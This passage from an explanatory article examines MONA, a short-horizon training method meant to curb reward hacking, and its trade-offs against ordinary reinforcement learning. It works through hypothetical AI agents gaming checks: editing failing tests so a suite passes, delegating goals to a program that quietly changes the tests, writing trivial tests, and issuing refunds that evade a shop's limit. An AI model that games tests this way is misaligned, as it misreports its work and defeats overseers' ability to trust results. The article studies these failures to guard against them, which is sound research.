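- If the rater doesn't foresee that a step will lead to a high score, the step earns no extra approval.
- If the rater foresees the high score and recognises the gaming behind it, the step earns disapproval.
- If the rater foresees the high score but not the gaming, the step earns approval that it shouldn't.

Lindner expected the last case to be rare, but Filan thought delegation could make it more common. An agent might hand a goal to another program, a company or a person, and a rater could correctly predict that the goal will be met without knowing how. In the billing example, the agent might propose giving the six failing tests to a second program that keeps trying changes until all six pass. A rater who expects this to succeed may approve it, even though the quickest way to succeed is to change the tests.

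A related objection is that protection against gaming comes only from the quality of the approval, not from the short horizon, because developers can get the same best behaviour with a long horizon. They can score each action by its approval minus the approval for the best action available in that situation. The best action then scores 0 and every other action scores less. If the agent can't tamper with the scores, it gets its highest total over a whole run by taking the best-approved action every time, which MONA also rewards.

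But the two methods agree only on how a perfect agent behaves. In the test-writing example, writing thorough tests now scores 0 and writing trivial tests scores −0.2. The best possible program passes all the tests in either case, so a program scores 0 if it passes them all and −0.4 if it passes 60%. The honest run therefore totals −0.4 and the gamed run −0.2. A perfect programmer would get 0 by writing thorough tests and a correct program, but an agent that is still learning does better with trivial tests. With a horizon of one step, thorough tests score higher however bad the program is.

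### Six approved changes

MONA helps with the billing program only if raters prefer honest work to the test changes. Suppose a clean test suite earns a reward of 1, and a rater gives 0.8 to reading the faulty code and 0.5 to changing a test. With ordinary reinforcement learning, each test change also gets credit for the clean suite that follows. With MONA, the first five changes earn only 0.5 each, so the agent earns more by reading the code.

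Unlike the earlier changes, the sixth completes the clean suite and immediately earns the reward of 1. Its total is 1.5, compared with 0.8 for starting an honest repair that takes several steps. So if an agent has repaired five bugs and finds the sixth difficult, MONA still rewards it for silencing the last test. The developers could remove this incentive by dropping the automatic reward and training on approval alone, but training would then depend more on the rater's judgement.

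Raters may also prefer the test changes, because each one is small, comes with a good reason and removes a failure immediately, while reading code for ten steps produces no visible result. If a rater gives 0.8 to each test change and 0.5 to reading the code, training one step at a time reinforces all six changes. It also reinforces the four $50 refunds that evade the shop's limit if a rater approves each one as good service. A short horizon removes the reward for setting up a later gain, but it doesn't help when the rater approves of the gaming steps themselves.

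### What a short horizon gives up

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a good strategy that a MONA agent could miss: move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a program trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning it, since human overseers would not have seen its value.

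Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less damaging than it seems. Lee took the move seriously when he returned to the board, and commentators began to see its point once it was played. Some openings that programs discovered make sense to people only about ten moves later, in games of roughly 200 moves. A panel of experts with time to think might therefore approve many moves that none of them would have invented.

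A mathematical result gives reason to expect such agents to surpass their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent does at least as well as an expert if it always chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, where approval equals the score the expert would achieve by taking over after that action. For example, if the expert's usual move wins 50% of the time and the expert estimates that another move wins 55% of the time, the agent plays the other move, and it can gain in the same way on later moves. The proof assumes that the estimates are exact, and it measures success by the reward in use, so it doesn't show that the reward reflects what people want.

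Real overseers have to make these estimates without knowing what will happen. If the support agent emails a courier about a lost parcel, a rater has to decide immediately whether that was a good idea. Ordinary training can wait for the courier's reply and use the result to judge the email. For tasks where people can judge results but have little idea which steps lead to them, giving up that information could make the agent perform much worse. Lindner was more optimistic about research, because he often recognises a good proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

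Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most gaming in them. Their experiments provide little evidence about how much performance MONA loses, since the rewards were flawed and MONA produced better programs. Filan suggested measuring this loss by training a Go program with approval from a much weaker player, such as a strong amateur, and seeing how far it surpassed that player. Go has an exact score, so any shortfall compared with ordinary training would show the loss from the short horizon.
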